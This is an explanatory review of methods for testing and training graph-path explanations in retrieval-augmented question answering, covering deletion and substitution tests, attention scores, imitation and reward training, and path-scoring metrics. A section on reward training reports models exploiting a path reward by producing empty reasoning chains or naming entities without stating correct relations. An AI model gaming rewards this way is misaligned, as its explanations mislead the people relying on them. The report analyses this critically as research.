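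A triple can resemble the answer without having caused it. In the Curie graph, the triple for Irène's birthplace resembles the answer "Paris" as much as the triple for her father's birthplace does. If a model ignored the graph and wrote "Paris" from memory, the evaluation would still count both triples as important, and a deletion test that correctly found no effect would score poorly. XGRAG's higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that it is better at finding what an answer depended on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may bias their evaluation.

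A graph extracted from text may have separate nodes for "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch", so deleting one can leave much of the same information available under another name. The same researchers found that merging such duplicates before the deletion test raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71 on the story of Goldilocks.

### When two paths support the same answer

Merging duplicate nodes doesn't help when two different paths lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has no stored information about the Curie family and answers with any city at the end of a path. Its prompt contains the marriage path and the daughter path, which share no triples.

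| Paths in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Paris |
| Marriage path only | Paris |
| Daughter path only | Paris |
| Neither | None |

If a prompt contains two paths that each lead to the answer, a model that relies on the prompt can still answer when either path is deleted. Each path therefore gets an importance of zero, just as it would if the model answered only from memory. Deleting both paths together distinguishes the two cases, because only a model that remembers the answer can still give it.

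Testing every combination takes much more computation as the number of paths grows, because three paths have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024. A common alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a path's effect over every possible order of adding the paths. In this example, whichever path comes first supplies the answer and the other adds nothing, so each path gets half the credit.

The result can also depend on which triple the test deletes. If the prompt contains only the marriage path and the co-parent path, deleting the birthplace triple they share breaks both, while deleting the marriage triple leaves the co-parent path intact. The test might therefore rate the birthplace triple as essential and the marriage triple as irrelevant, even if the model had used only the marriage path.

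Parametric memory is a further difficulty because removing paths from the prompt leaves it intact. Many models may use a path when the prompt contains one and otherwise rely on memory. Such a model would still answer "Paris" after every path was removed. The test would then show no dependence, even though the model took its original answer from the path.

### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

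Replacing a fact can distinguish cases that deleting it can't. For example, three models might all remember where Pierre Curie came from and receive a prompt containing only the marriage path. The first model follows a path if it is relevant to the question, the second copies the last entity of any path, and the third uses only its memory. The first two fall back on memory if they have no usable path.

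| Change to the path | Follows a relevant path | Copies the last entity | Uses only memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Delete the path | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Change "Paris" to "Lyon" | Lyon | Lyon | Paris |
| Change "Paris" to "Lyon" and "spouse" to "colleague" | Paris | Lyon | Paris |

Deleting the path produces the same answer from all three models. Changing the city identifies the model that relies on memory. Changing both the city and the relation identifies the one that copies the last entity, since a colleague's birthplace doesn't answer a question about a husband. This last distinction is important to readers because a model that ignores the relations would be just as likely to use the daughter path.

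With a real model, a changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one. If the model switches to "Lyon", the altered path almost certainly caused the change, since little else would lead it to name that city. If it stays with "Paris", it may have ignored the path, or it may have processed the path but rejected the altered fact because it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. A test with invented people would avoid this problem, but it would show how the model handles unfamiliar facts, not whether it used the path for this question.

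The test also has to change every path that supports the original answer. If "Lyon" replaces "Paris" in the marriage path but the daughter path still ends at Paris, the two paths conflict, and the model's answer may reflect how it handles conflicts.

In the ConflictQA experiments, false triples cut Qwen3-8B's F1 on one-hop questions by about three quarters, so most of its answers must have been sensitive to the triples.

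Neither KGRAG-Ex nor XGRAG replaces facts in this way. Balanos and colleagues leave adding edges, reversing them and inserting invented nodes to future work. XGRAG can replace an entity's name with a synonym, but the fact stays the same, so this tests the model's sensitivity to wording.

A prompt can also tell the model to assume that its first answer was wrong. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two such prompts to estimate how confident a system should be. One attributes the error to poor retrieved material, and the other to improper use of the material. The model receives the same paths each time. If its three answers are "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon", the system gives Paris a probability of 0.67 and Lyon 0.33.

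Ren and colleagues describe these prompts as causal interventions and report that the method makes the system's confidence match its accuracy more closely. But a switch to "Lyon" could mean only that the model accepted the statement that its first answer was wrong. An answer might also stay the same after both prompts whether it came from memory or from the path. The scoring instructions also require the same probabilities for all three prompts, so the scores can't show that one prompt had more effect than another.

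### What an average effect leaves unknown

When Fu and colleagues set S-Path-RAG's path vectors to zero, F1 dropped 21.4%, which is good evidence that the system as a whole uses them. They don't name the benchmark for this test or say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative and the benchmark was WebQSP, F1 would fall from 78.2% to about 61.5%.

Some of the drop may come from giving the model an input it wasn't trained on. In a separate comparison, Fu and colleagues evaluated a version of the system without the injected vectors, and its F1 was only 5.8 points lower on WebQSP and 6.7 points lower on CWQ, a relative loss of 7% to 9%. They don't explain why this loss is so much smaller than the drop in the zeroing test. If they trained this version without the vectors, it could have learned to answer without them, whereas the zeroing test removed them from a model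 trained with them.

A user can't tell from either figure whether a particular answer depended on its paths. Suppose 100 questions have one correct answer each and accuracy falls by 21 points. The drop could mean that 21 answers depended entirely on the paths and 79 did not depend on them at all, or that 40 correct answers became wrong and 19 wrong ones became correct.

Fu and colleagues do define a measure for individual paths:

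Causal(p) = log P(a | q, all paths) − log P(a | q, all paths except p)

where P is the probability that the model gives to answer a for question q. If removing the marriage path lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.6, the measure is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. It is zero if the probability stays the same and negative if the path had made the answer less likely. Because it uses probabilities, it can detect an effect that is too small to change the answer.

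However, they report only the average result of removing all the paths' vectors at once. Measuring each path separately would require one extra run per path, which is practical for a short list. Like any test that deletes one path at a time, this would still underestimate the effect of paths that duplicate one another.

### Removing the language model's contribution

The tests so far remove or change the path and leave the model's memory in place. Older systems that join a language model to a graph neural network allow the opposite test, because the two parts are separate and the graph network can run without the language model. If the graph network alone gives the same answer as the full system, an explanation drawn from the graph is more likely to reflect how the system reached that answer.

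Zhai and Zubiaga call their version of this test LM-KG Fidelity. They disconnect the language model from the layers where the two networks exchange information, without any retraining, and calculate

F_KG = (number of questions with the same prediction before and after) ÷ N

where N is the number of questions. They tested three systems on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each. The test results before and after a change to the training were as follows:

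| System | Fidelity, original training | Fidelity, new training | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8% | 98.7% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| GreaseLM | 40.7% | 98.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MHGRN | 51.0% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Two sets of random guesses would agree on about 20% of these questions, so the original scores are low. For QA-GNN and GreaseLM, the graph network alone gave a different answer from the full system on about 60% of questions. A path taken from that network would be a poor guide to those answers. (Zhai and Zubiaga's text gives QA-GNN's original fidelity as 75.7% at one point, but the figure of 39.8% in their table matches the gain of 58.9 points that they report.)

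The new training adds a penalty when the full system and the disconnected version give different probabilities to the choices. A large rise in fidelity is therefore expected, since the training rewards nearly the same thing the score measures. The rise still shows that the graph network can learn to reproduce the full system's choices, and it did so without reducing accuracy on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose by about 10 points for two of the systems and fell by 0.8 points for the third.

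Agreement between the two versions doesn't show that any particular path produced the answer. Zhai and Zubiaga tested for this by masking nodes in order of the weight the graph network gave them. When they masked about a tenth of the node features, the original QA-GNN's accuracy barely changed, while the retrained version lost around 10%. Masking the highest-weighted nodes also lowered accuracy faster than masking random ones. This suggests that the weights in the retrained system point to nodes that affect its answers, at least on average.

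This test is hard to apply to systems that put paths in a prompt. In these systems, the same language model reads the path and stores the memories, so researchers can't turn off its memory without also affecting how it reads the path.

### Attention as evidence of dependence

When a language model writes a word, its attention weights determine how much information it draws from each earlier token. High attention to a path does not necessarily mean that the answer depended on it. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind XGRAG, use attention to help detect hallucinations. They argue that models make errors when they concentrate too much on the shortest path and neglect other facts.

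Their Path Reliance Degree (PRD) compares the attention that goes to tokens on the shortest path with the attention that goes to all other tokens:

PRD = average of (α_path − α_other)

where α_path and α_other are the two shares of attention, and the average covers every layer, every attention head and every token of the answer. The score runs from −1, when no attention goes to the path, to 1, when all of it does.

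A second measure, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), compares the model's internal representation of its answer with representations of the retrieved triples:

SAS = (1/T) · Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, hₜ is the model's internal vector for token t, and gᵢ is the vector for triple i. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each token's score is its highest cosine with any triple, and SAS is the average of these scores. Li and colleagues treat a low SAS as a sign that the model may have relied less on the triples and more on its parametric memory.

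They calculated both scores for 5,000 answers by Llama-2-7B to one-hop questions about films. Each prompt contained about 20 triples, always including those on the shortest paths to the correct answers. Wrong answers had a slightly higher average PRD than right ones (d = −0.18). Here d is the right answers' average minus the wrong answers' average, measured in standard deviations. The difference in SAS was larger (d = 0.60), with wrong answers scoring lower.

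With 5,000 answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so measuring how well each score identifies wrong answers is more informative. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information given to the detector | AUC, Llama-2-7B | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
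| PRD only | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS only | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.83 | 0.85 |

PRD alone was barely better than guessing for Llama-2-7B and practically no better for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest improvement came from surface features of the answer, such as length, word repetition and number of commas. Li and colleagues don't report a detector that uses only these features, so it is unclear how much the two internal scores add. The final detector may be useful, but its success is weak evidence about whether reliance on paths causes errors.

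A further comparison gives more direct reason for doubt. Li and colleagues divided the answers at the median of each score and calculated the share of wrong answers in each group:

| | Low SAS | High SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Low PRD | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| High PRD | 10.9% | 9.5% |

When SAS was high, answers with more attention to the path were wrong more often, as the theory predicts, but when SAS was low, they were wrong only half as often. If the four groups were the same size, 10.2% of high-PRD answers would be wrong, compared with 13.6% of low-PRD answers, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Li and colleagues call the high error rate in the low-PRD, low-SAS group counterintuitive and suggest that broad attention is harmful when the model fails to incorporate the information in its input.

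The "high" and "low" groups also differ less in attention than their labels suggest. The two shares of attention add up to 1, so the high group's average PRD of roughly 0.75 means that about 88% of the attention went to the path, and the low group's average of roughly 0.70 means about 85%. The study therefore compares only answers for which most of the attention went to the path, and it can't show what happens when little of it does.

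The meaning of "path" is also a problem here. The researchers used the correct answers to find the shortest paths, and each question needs only one hop, so the path is often the fact that the question asks for, such as a film's year of release. Paying close attention to that fact would usually be sensible, so calling it over-reliance is odd. Also, nobody could calculate PRD in the same way for a new question, because they wouldn't yet know the correct answer.

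The study's main limitation is that it measures attention without changing it. A difficult question might both shift the model's attention and lead to a wrong answer, even if the shift didn't cause the error. To show that attention to the path causes errors, researchers would have to increase or reduce that attention for the same question and see whether the answer changed.

The attention results for S-Path-RAG need similar caution. Fu and colleagues found that 38.7% of the attention in the layers that read the path vectors went to those vectors, and that the weight the system gave a path had a correlation of 0.82 with the attention the path received. But training penalized any difference between the two, so it would have pushed them together whether or not the paths helped the model answer. The drop in F1 after the researchers zeroed the vectors is better evidence that the answers depended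 on them, because this test changed the input and measured the effect on the answers.

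## Training models to write explanations that follow graph paths

Many systems show the reader a paragraph of reasoning instead of a bare path, and developers can train a model to make these paragraphs follow the graph. In imitation training, the model learns from example explanations built from graph paths. In reward training, it writes its own explanations, and a program gives higher scores to those that match a path.

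Either kind of training could improve the answers, make the explanations resemble graph paths, or make them accurately describe what the answer depended on, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a model might learn to mention Pierre Curie before it writes "Paris", so that its text resembles the marriage path, but still answer "Paris" if he were left out.

### Imitating explanations written by a larger model

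In KG-TRACES, by Wu and colleagues, a large model (Qwen-72B-Instruct) writes the training explanations. It receives a question, the correct answer and candidate paths, and writes steps that lead to the answer. It tags each step as taken from the graph or inferred, and as effective or ineffective for reaching the answer.

The prompt includes an example about a 2010 film directed by Christopher Nolan and starring Leonardo DiCaprio. The sample explanation cites one triple for the actor and one for the director, then answers *Inception* without checking the year. The answer is still correct, but the example shows the large model that an explanation can skip a condition.

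Because the large model already has the answer, its text justifies the answer rather than recording how the model found it. The smaller model trained on these texts doesn't receive the answer to a test question and writes its reasoning first, so its answer can depend on that reasoning. Wu and colleagues intend the "effective" tag to mark causal relevance, but the large model assigns it by judgement, and nobody tested whether removing a step changed the answer.

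Three language models scored 2,000 of these training explanations, giving averages of 8.1 out of 10 on WebQSP and 7.4 on CWQ. Human reviewers found 86% of 50 WebQSP explanations and 83% of 100 CWQ explanations logically sound and factually correct. Wu and colleagues did not filter the explanations, so roughly one in six may be flawed. The language models scored the explanations without seeing the candidate paths, so they could not check whether a step tagged as taken from the graph was actually in it.

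The smaller model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, learns three tasks at once:

L = L_relation + L_triple + L_process

The first two terms train it to predict relation paths and full reasoning paths. The third trains it to reproduce the explanations:

L_process = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | q, p, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

where q is the question, p the supplied paths and yⱼ the j-th token of the training explanation. The loss gives no extra weight to the words that state a relation.

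Wu and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. All the versions below retrieved paths from the graph at test time:

| Training | Hits@1, WebQSP | Hits@1, CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full KG-TRACES | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Without the explanations | 83.9% | 62.3% |
| Without the full reasoning paths | 85.5% | 64.6% |
| With explanations but no tags | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| Reasoning on Graphs, retrained on the same base model | 80.3% | 50.7% |

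Learning from explanations added just over three points on each benchmark, which is good evidence that it improves answers. Accuracy was higher without the tags. In a second setting, where the prompt also contained paths the model had predicted, removing the tags lowered Hits@1 on WebQSP from 86.2% to 84.9% but raised it on CWQ from 64.9% to 65.8%.

The large lead over Reasoning on Graphs calls for some caution, because Luo and colleagues had reported scores of 85.7% and 62.6% for that method with an older base model, well above the retrained version's. KG-TRACES beats those published scores by only 1.4 and 3.0 points.

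### How well the source tags match the paths

The tags mainly help readers, who can check the inferred steps more carefully. To test the tags, Wu and colleagues took 300 questions, half from each benchmark, whose explanations contained both graph and inferred tags. They removed the tags and had a language model, GPT6-Sol, judge whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Tag | Claims | Supported by the paths | Not supported |
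|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) | 331 (19.0%) |
| Inferred | 814 | 212 (26.0%) | 602 (74.0%) |

The tags agreed with the judge for 79% of the claims. Agreement would have been 64% if every claim had been tagged as taken from the graph, so the tags carry some information. But a reader relies on them most for claims that the paths don't support, and 331 of those 933 claims (35%) were tagged as taken from the graph.

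Explanations in this sample had about six graph-tagged claims on average. If each claim had an independent 81% chance of being supported, about 29% of explanations would have all their claims supported. Errors probably cluster in the worse explanations, so the real share of fully supported explanations may be higher. A system already has the paths, so it could avoid much of this problem by running the judge's check before it shows an explanation.

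A claim that the paths support may also have had no influence on the answer. The check can't detect this because it only compares the explanation with the paths.

### Learning from paths but answering without them

In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2026) present fs1, which uses the graph only to prepare training data. They gave two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, CWQ questions and the shortest Wikidata paths between each question's entities and its correct answers. They kept the 3,886 reasoning texts that ended in a correct answer and trained eight smaller models on them. At test time these models receive only the question, so the facts in their explanations come from parametric memory.

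The main result is a gain of 6 to 14 percentage points in pass@16 for a 32-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions. Pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶), although a user who asked once would usually get a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as an upper bound, because a real system would still have to pick the right attempt.

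They also trained the models on 3,434 texts that the same two reasoning models had written without any paths. With a single attempt, the 32-billion-parameter model had the following accuracy on three of the six sets:

| Training | CWQ | SimpleQA | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 8.7% | 62.1% |
| Texts written without paths | 47.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| Texts written with paths (fs1) | 47.7% | 7.8% | 57.6% |

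Most of the gain on CWQ therefore came from learning to reason at length, with or without a graph. Across eight models and six question sets, training on the texts written without paths gave the higher single-attempt score in 33 of 48 comparisons. At pass@16, fs1 did best on SimpleQA questions that need three or more hops, but that group includes questions for which the researchers had no recorded relations and assumed a long path.

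Filtering by the final answer also lets poor explanations into the training data. In one example, the model must name the geographic region of the country that used the Ottoman lira. The supplied path goes from the diplomat Konstantin Bazili to his birthplace, Istanbul, and then by the relation "work location" to the Near East. The path doesn't mention the currency, and its last step makes no sense because a city has no work location. QwQ-32B used knowledge from its training to link the currency to the Ottoman Empire, then used the path as a hint, writing "I think the intended answer is the Near East region". The answer was correct, so the text became a training example. A model trained to imitate it may learn to guess the intended answer.

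Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that supplying paths doesn't guarantee correct intermediate steps. They scored the final answers, not the steps.

### Rewarding an explanation for naming the entities on a path

Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce a particular text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several texts for each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to multiple-choice medical questions. A language model wrote each question from a path in a medical knowledge graph, and that path serves as the question's reference path.

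The reward starts with coverage, the share of the path's entities that the explanation names:

coverage(r, P) = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

T(r) is the set of tokens in the explanation r, and T(P) is the set of tokens for the entities on path P. The path reward is

R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × I, 1.5)

where I is 1 if the explanation names at least two entities on the path and 0 otherwise. A further factor lowers the reward for repetitive text. The total also includes an answer reward, which is +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

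*Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) uses the same formula and constants but sets the path reward to zero when the answer is wrong. It takes this rule, called gating, from *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026).

Suppose the question asks where Marie Curie's husband came from and the options include Paris and Lyon. The reference is the marriage path, whose entities are Marie Curie, Pierre Curie and Paris. If each name counts as one token and no text is repetitive, the rewards are as follows:

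| Explanation | Answer | Coverage | Total without gating | Total with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's husband was Pierre Curie, who came from Paris. | Paris | 3/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Marie Curie's brother was Pierre Curie, who came from Paris. | Paris | 3/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Marie Curie's daughter came from Paris. | Paris | 2/3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Her husband came from Paris. | Paris | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
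| Marie Curie's husband was Pierre Curie, who worked in Paris but came from Lyon. | Lyon | 3/3 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The text that wrongly calls Pierre Curie a brother has full coverage and earns the highest possible reward, because the formula doesn't measure relations. The irrelevant text about the daughter earns more than twice as much as the short, true statement about the husband. Gating corrects only the reward in the last row. Without gating, a wrong answer that names every entity scores as well as a right answer that names one.

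*Explore-on-Graph* uses a stricter path reward, the share of the path's triples whose head, relation and tail all appear somewhere in the text. The reward would be zero for the "brother" text, which contains neither "spouse" nor "place of birth", but also for the correct text in the first row, which uses "husband" and "came from". A text stating that Pierre Curie was *not* the spouse of Marie Curie, and that his place of birth was Paris, would receive the full path reward.

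### Safeguards against empty mentions

The rule about two entities and the repetition penalty make it harder to earn a reward with a few stray or repeated names. The cap of 1.5 has no effect, because full coverage and the bonus for two entities add up to 1.5. Stephen and Jha also penalize long texts, because a model can otherwise keep writing until it happens to mention the right words. They use a larger answer reward, +1 or −1, and limit the path reward to 0.8 so that correctness counts for more.

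Kansal and Jha found that one version of their reward was easy to exploit. It gave points for words such as "first" and "therefore" and for numbered lists, and the model learned to produce chains of reasoning that accomplished nothing. They note that another version, based on word overlap with a reference explanation, did not check the connections between entities. Their path reward does not check them either. Their outline of the algorithm refers to checking triples, but the formula counts only entities.

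The way training uses the scores can weaken these safeguards too. The method, group relative policy optimization, compares each text with the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the text's total reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. A positive Aᵢ makes the text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Kansal and Jha, like Fonseka and Jha, generate only two texts per question. With two different rewards, this formula always gives values of equal size and opposite sign, however small the difference. If both answers are correct, naming one more entity can therefore have as much effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

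A judge that checked each stated relation would close the largest gap, but it would require an extra model call for every training text and would make mistakes of its own.

### Transfer from short paths to longer ones

Kansal and Jha first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate explanations for 19,660 questions, then trained it with rewards on another 5,000. The imitation stage was necessary. In trials with an eight-billion-parameter model, reward training alone never beat imitation alone. *Reward on Path* also reports substantially worse performance when its path-writing model skips the imitation stage.

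The model was trained on questions from paths of one to three hops and tested on 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops. It answered 83.62% correctly, compared with 75.95% for a model trained to imitate explanations for all 24,660 questions. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, so the improvement carried over to longer paths than those in training.

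This comparison doesn't isolate the path reward, because the second model had no reward training of any kind. The trials with the smaller model do:

| Reward after imitation training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86% |
| Answer only, with the penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Path and answer, with the penalty | 82.20% |
| Path and answer, without the penalty | 68.03% |
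| All the rewards they tried | 55.21% |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained, and adding the path reward produced the other 2.7. That gain is useful, but the path reward did harm when wrong answers carried no penalty. Results this sensitive to the settings need repeating before anyone can be confident in a 2.7-point difference.

Fonseka and Jha tested the gated reward on questions about diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties slowly. They trained models to imitate explanations for one-hop questions, then trained them with rewards on one- and two-hop questions, and finally tested them on questions of three to five hops. Before the reward stage, they gave some models extra training, called "repair", on facts the models had got wrong.

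Reward training added 0.1 to 1.2 points to the unrepaired models' scores and 1.3 to 3.3 points to the repaired models' scores. The best model scored 93.4% on five-hop gastroparesis questions written with supporting context, compared with 83.5% for the original model. Reward training contributed 2.8 points of that 9.9-point gain, and the rest came before it.

Fonseka and Jha also report 100% accuracy on one-hop questions after repair, but they had removed questions they judged invalid or the model could not learn. For the gastroparesis model trained with context, this left 5,922 of 6,018 questions. Counting the 96 removed questions as wrong would give 98.4%. None of the nine models they compare was trained with an answer reward but without the path reward, so the effect of the gated path reward is unknown.

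A question with a five-hop reference path may need fewer than five facts to answer. In one of Kansal and Jha's examples, a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, has trouble eating enough during chemotherapy, and the question is what matters most when choosing a treatment to improve her nutrition and muscle mass. The reference path runs through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The model correctly chose the risk of birth defects, but its explanation never mentions brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Answering the question required little more than the fact that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus.

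Shortcuts like this may help explain why the model scored higher on five-hop questions (89.33%) than at any lower hop count. Stephen and Jha discard paths whose two ends are directly connected in the graph, which should remove some of these shortcuts.

### Better answers, resemblance and dependence

The experiments mostly test answers rather than explanations. Only Wu and colleagues check how far finished explanations agree with the supplied paths. They report 81.0% agreement for the trained model but don't compare it with a model that had no explanation training, so the figure doesn't show how much the training helped. Kansal and Jha, like Fonseka and Jha, calculate coverage for every text during reward training but report accuracy, not how coverage changed. The Ewing's sarcoma example shows that a model trained this way can still write a correct explanation that skips much of its path.

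The same explanation also makes the obvious mistake of stating that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, although its answer is based on the risk to a pregnancy. Neither the path reward nor the answer reward would penalize this mistake.

None of these experiments tests whether the model's answer depends on its explanation. In both papers on path rewards, accuracy changed little when the answer options were shuffled, but this only shows that the models don't rely heavily on the order of the options. For KG-TRACES, researchers could test dependence by replacing facts in the supplied paths, as in the intervention tests described earlier. The reward-trained models receive no path at test time, so researchers would have to change the explanation itself. They could stop the model just before its final answer, replace a key fact in its reasoning and let it continue. If the answer never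 changed, it probably didn't depend on the explanation.

The rewards do little to train a model to pass such a test. A model that would answer "Paris" without an explanation can get a higher reward by adding the names of Marie and Pierre Curie, whether or not they affect its answer. Gating only requires the answer to be correct, so the explanation need not have contributed to it.

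## Scoring path explanations

A program can score an answer by comparing it with a list of correct answers, but before a path can be scored, someone has to decide which facts the question needs. A system can do well on answers while finding only some of those facts.

Take the question "Where was the father of Marie Curie's child born?" In the Curie graph, it needs the three triples of the co-parent path, which lead from Marie Curie to her daughter Irène, from Irène to her father Pierre, and from Pierre to Paris. Suppose a system retrieves these four triples:

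| Retrieved triple | Needed? |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie → child → Irène Joliot-Curie | Yes |
| Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris | Yes |
| Irène Joliot-Curie → place of birth → Paris | No |
| Marie Curie → place of birth → Warsaw | No |

The system found two of the three triples the question needs, missing the one that names Irène's father, so recall is 67%. It retrieved four triples in total, so precision is 50% and F1 is 57%. The answer hit, which records only whether a correct answer appears in the retrieved set, is 1. A model given these triples would probably answer "Paris" and be scored as correct. But the only unbroken chain from Marie Curie to Paris is the daughter path, which gives the wrong person's birthplace.

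Average recall can hide incomplete paths. An average of 67% could mean that two-thirds of the questions had all their triples and the rest had none, or that every question was missing one triple out of three, so no path was complete. The share of questions with a complete path distinguishes the two cases, but papers rarely report it.

### Matching written reasoning to a graph

Models often write their explanations as sentences, which a program has to turn into triples before it can compare them with a graph. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* for models that answered from parametric memory alone. They used questions of two or more hops from CWQ and GrailQA and prompted the models to write one fact per step in a fixed format.

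For each step, a program finds the ten most similar triples in Freebase and gives each one the score

score = (τ + ε_h + ε_t) / 3

where τ is the similarity of the step and the triple as numerical vectors, and ε_h and ε_t measure how much of the head's and tail's names appears in the step. If the best score for any step is below 0.7, the program records a factual error. Otherwise it checks that each triple starts where the last one ended and that the chain ends at a correct answer.

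This test is lenient about relations. If a step names both entities in full, ε_h and ε_t are both 1, so τ needs to be only 0.1 for the score to reach 0.7. The sentence "Marie Curie's brother was Pierre Curie" would almost certainly match the triple for their marriage. Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning that passes this test "faithful", but it's closer to what this report calls grounded. The daughter path would also pass, because it is a connected chain of real triples that ends at Paris.

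The F1 scores for four of their six models were as follows:

| Model | Answers, CWQ | Reasoning, CWQ | Answers, GrailQA | Reasoning, GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5% | 25.2% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5% | 15.9% | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT | 49.9% | 37.1% | 23.7% | 4.2% |

These models all date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the two columns for each benchmark may still rank models differently. Vicuna answered more CWQ questions correctly than Mistral, but much less of its reasoning passed.

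On average across the six models, the reasoning score was 15.76 points below the answer score on CWQ and 16.44 points below it on GrailQA. The average reasoning score was about 63% of the average answer score on CWQ but only 12% on GrailQA, so the program accepted the reasoning for few of the correct GrailQA answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size. On GrailQA, it rises from 11.7 points for a seven-billion-parameter model to 19.5 for ChatGPT, but on CWQ, ChatGPT's gap (12.7 points) is slightly smaller than that of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen (13.1).

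Two human experts then evaluated the paths that the program had built from 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses. They judged 95.4% of the paths the program accepted to be sound, but the program had accepted only 83.9% of the paths they judged sound. If these rates held for the whole test set, the number of sound paths would be about 14% higher than reported. ChatGPT's reasoning score would rise from 37% to 42%, and its gap on CWQ would shrink from 13 points to about 8, so the program's errors explain only part of the gap.

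The method also assumes that the graph is complete. If a model writes a true statement that Freebase doesn't contain, the program may find no close match and record a factual error. Factual errors were the most common errors on both benchmarks, and some of them could be true statements missing from Freebase.

### When a path differs from the reference

Sun and colleagues compared Think-on-Graph's explored paths with a reference, the relations in each benchmark question's database query, using

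overlap = |Rel(paths) ∩ Rel(query)| / |Rel(query)|

where Rel lists the different relations in the paths or the query. They looked only at questions that the system had answered correctly. Averaged over WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA, the paths matched the query fully for about 30% of these questions and not at all for about 21%. For the remaining half, they matched in part.

Sun and colleagues take the 21% as evidence that the system found new routes to the answer. Some of these paths may well be new routes, but in other cases the system may have explored irrelevant relations, given up and answered correctly from memory, which would also produce no overlap. In the same analysis, roughly 20% of the correct answers relied only on the model's own knowledge, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many answers fall into both groups.

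The formula also ignores extra relations, so paths that contain them can still get a full match. It compares relations without their entities, so it can give good and bad paths the same score. In the table below, the question is where Marie Curie's husband was born, and the reference is the marriage path. The last row assumes that the graph also has a node for the Curies' wedding, much as Freebase has nodes for marriages.

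| Path | Relation overlap | Needed triples found | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage path | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Daughter path | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No, it is about the wrong person |
| Co-parent path | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Not fully, it records no marriage |
| Marie Curie → wedding → Curie wedding → groom → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Yes |

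The wedding path is as good an explanation as the reference, but it has the same overlap as the daughter path. Counting triples distinguishes the wedding path from the daughter path, but not from the co-parent path. A low score is therefore a reason to examine a path, but not enough to reject it. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each path with several reference paths, when the query yields more than one, and keeping the best match. This helps only if the reference paths include the alternative explanation.

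An alternative path can also reach the right answer without justifying it. One of Sun and colleagues' examples is "What is mascot Phillie Phanatic's team's spring training stadium?" The reference query goes from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies and then through two relations about training grounds. Think-on-Graph instead went from the team through "arena stadium" to Bright House Field, which is the answer in Freebase. Its path shares one of the reference query's three relations. Sun and colleagues present this as a new reasoning path, but it is not sufficient because "arena stadium" doesn't distinguish a spring training ground from the stadium where a team plays its regular season.

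The name Bright House Field was also out of date. Sun and colleagues note that the ballpark had been renamed Spectrum Field, but by the time they wrote, in 2023, it had become BayCare Ballpark. The system's answer matched the benchmark's, but both were wrong.

### Errors in the benchmarks

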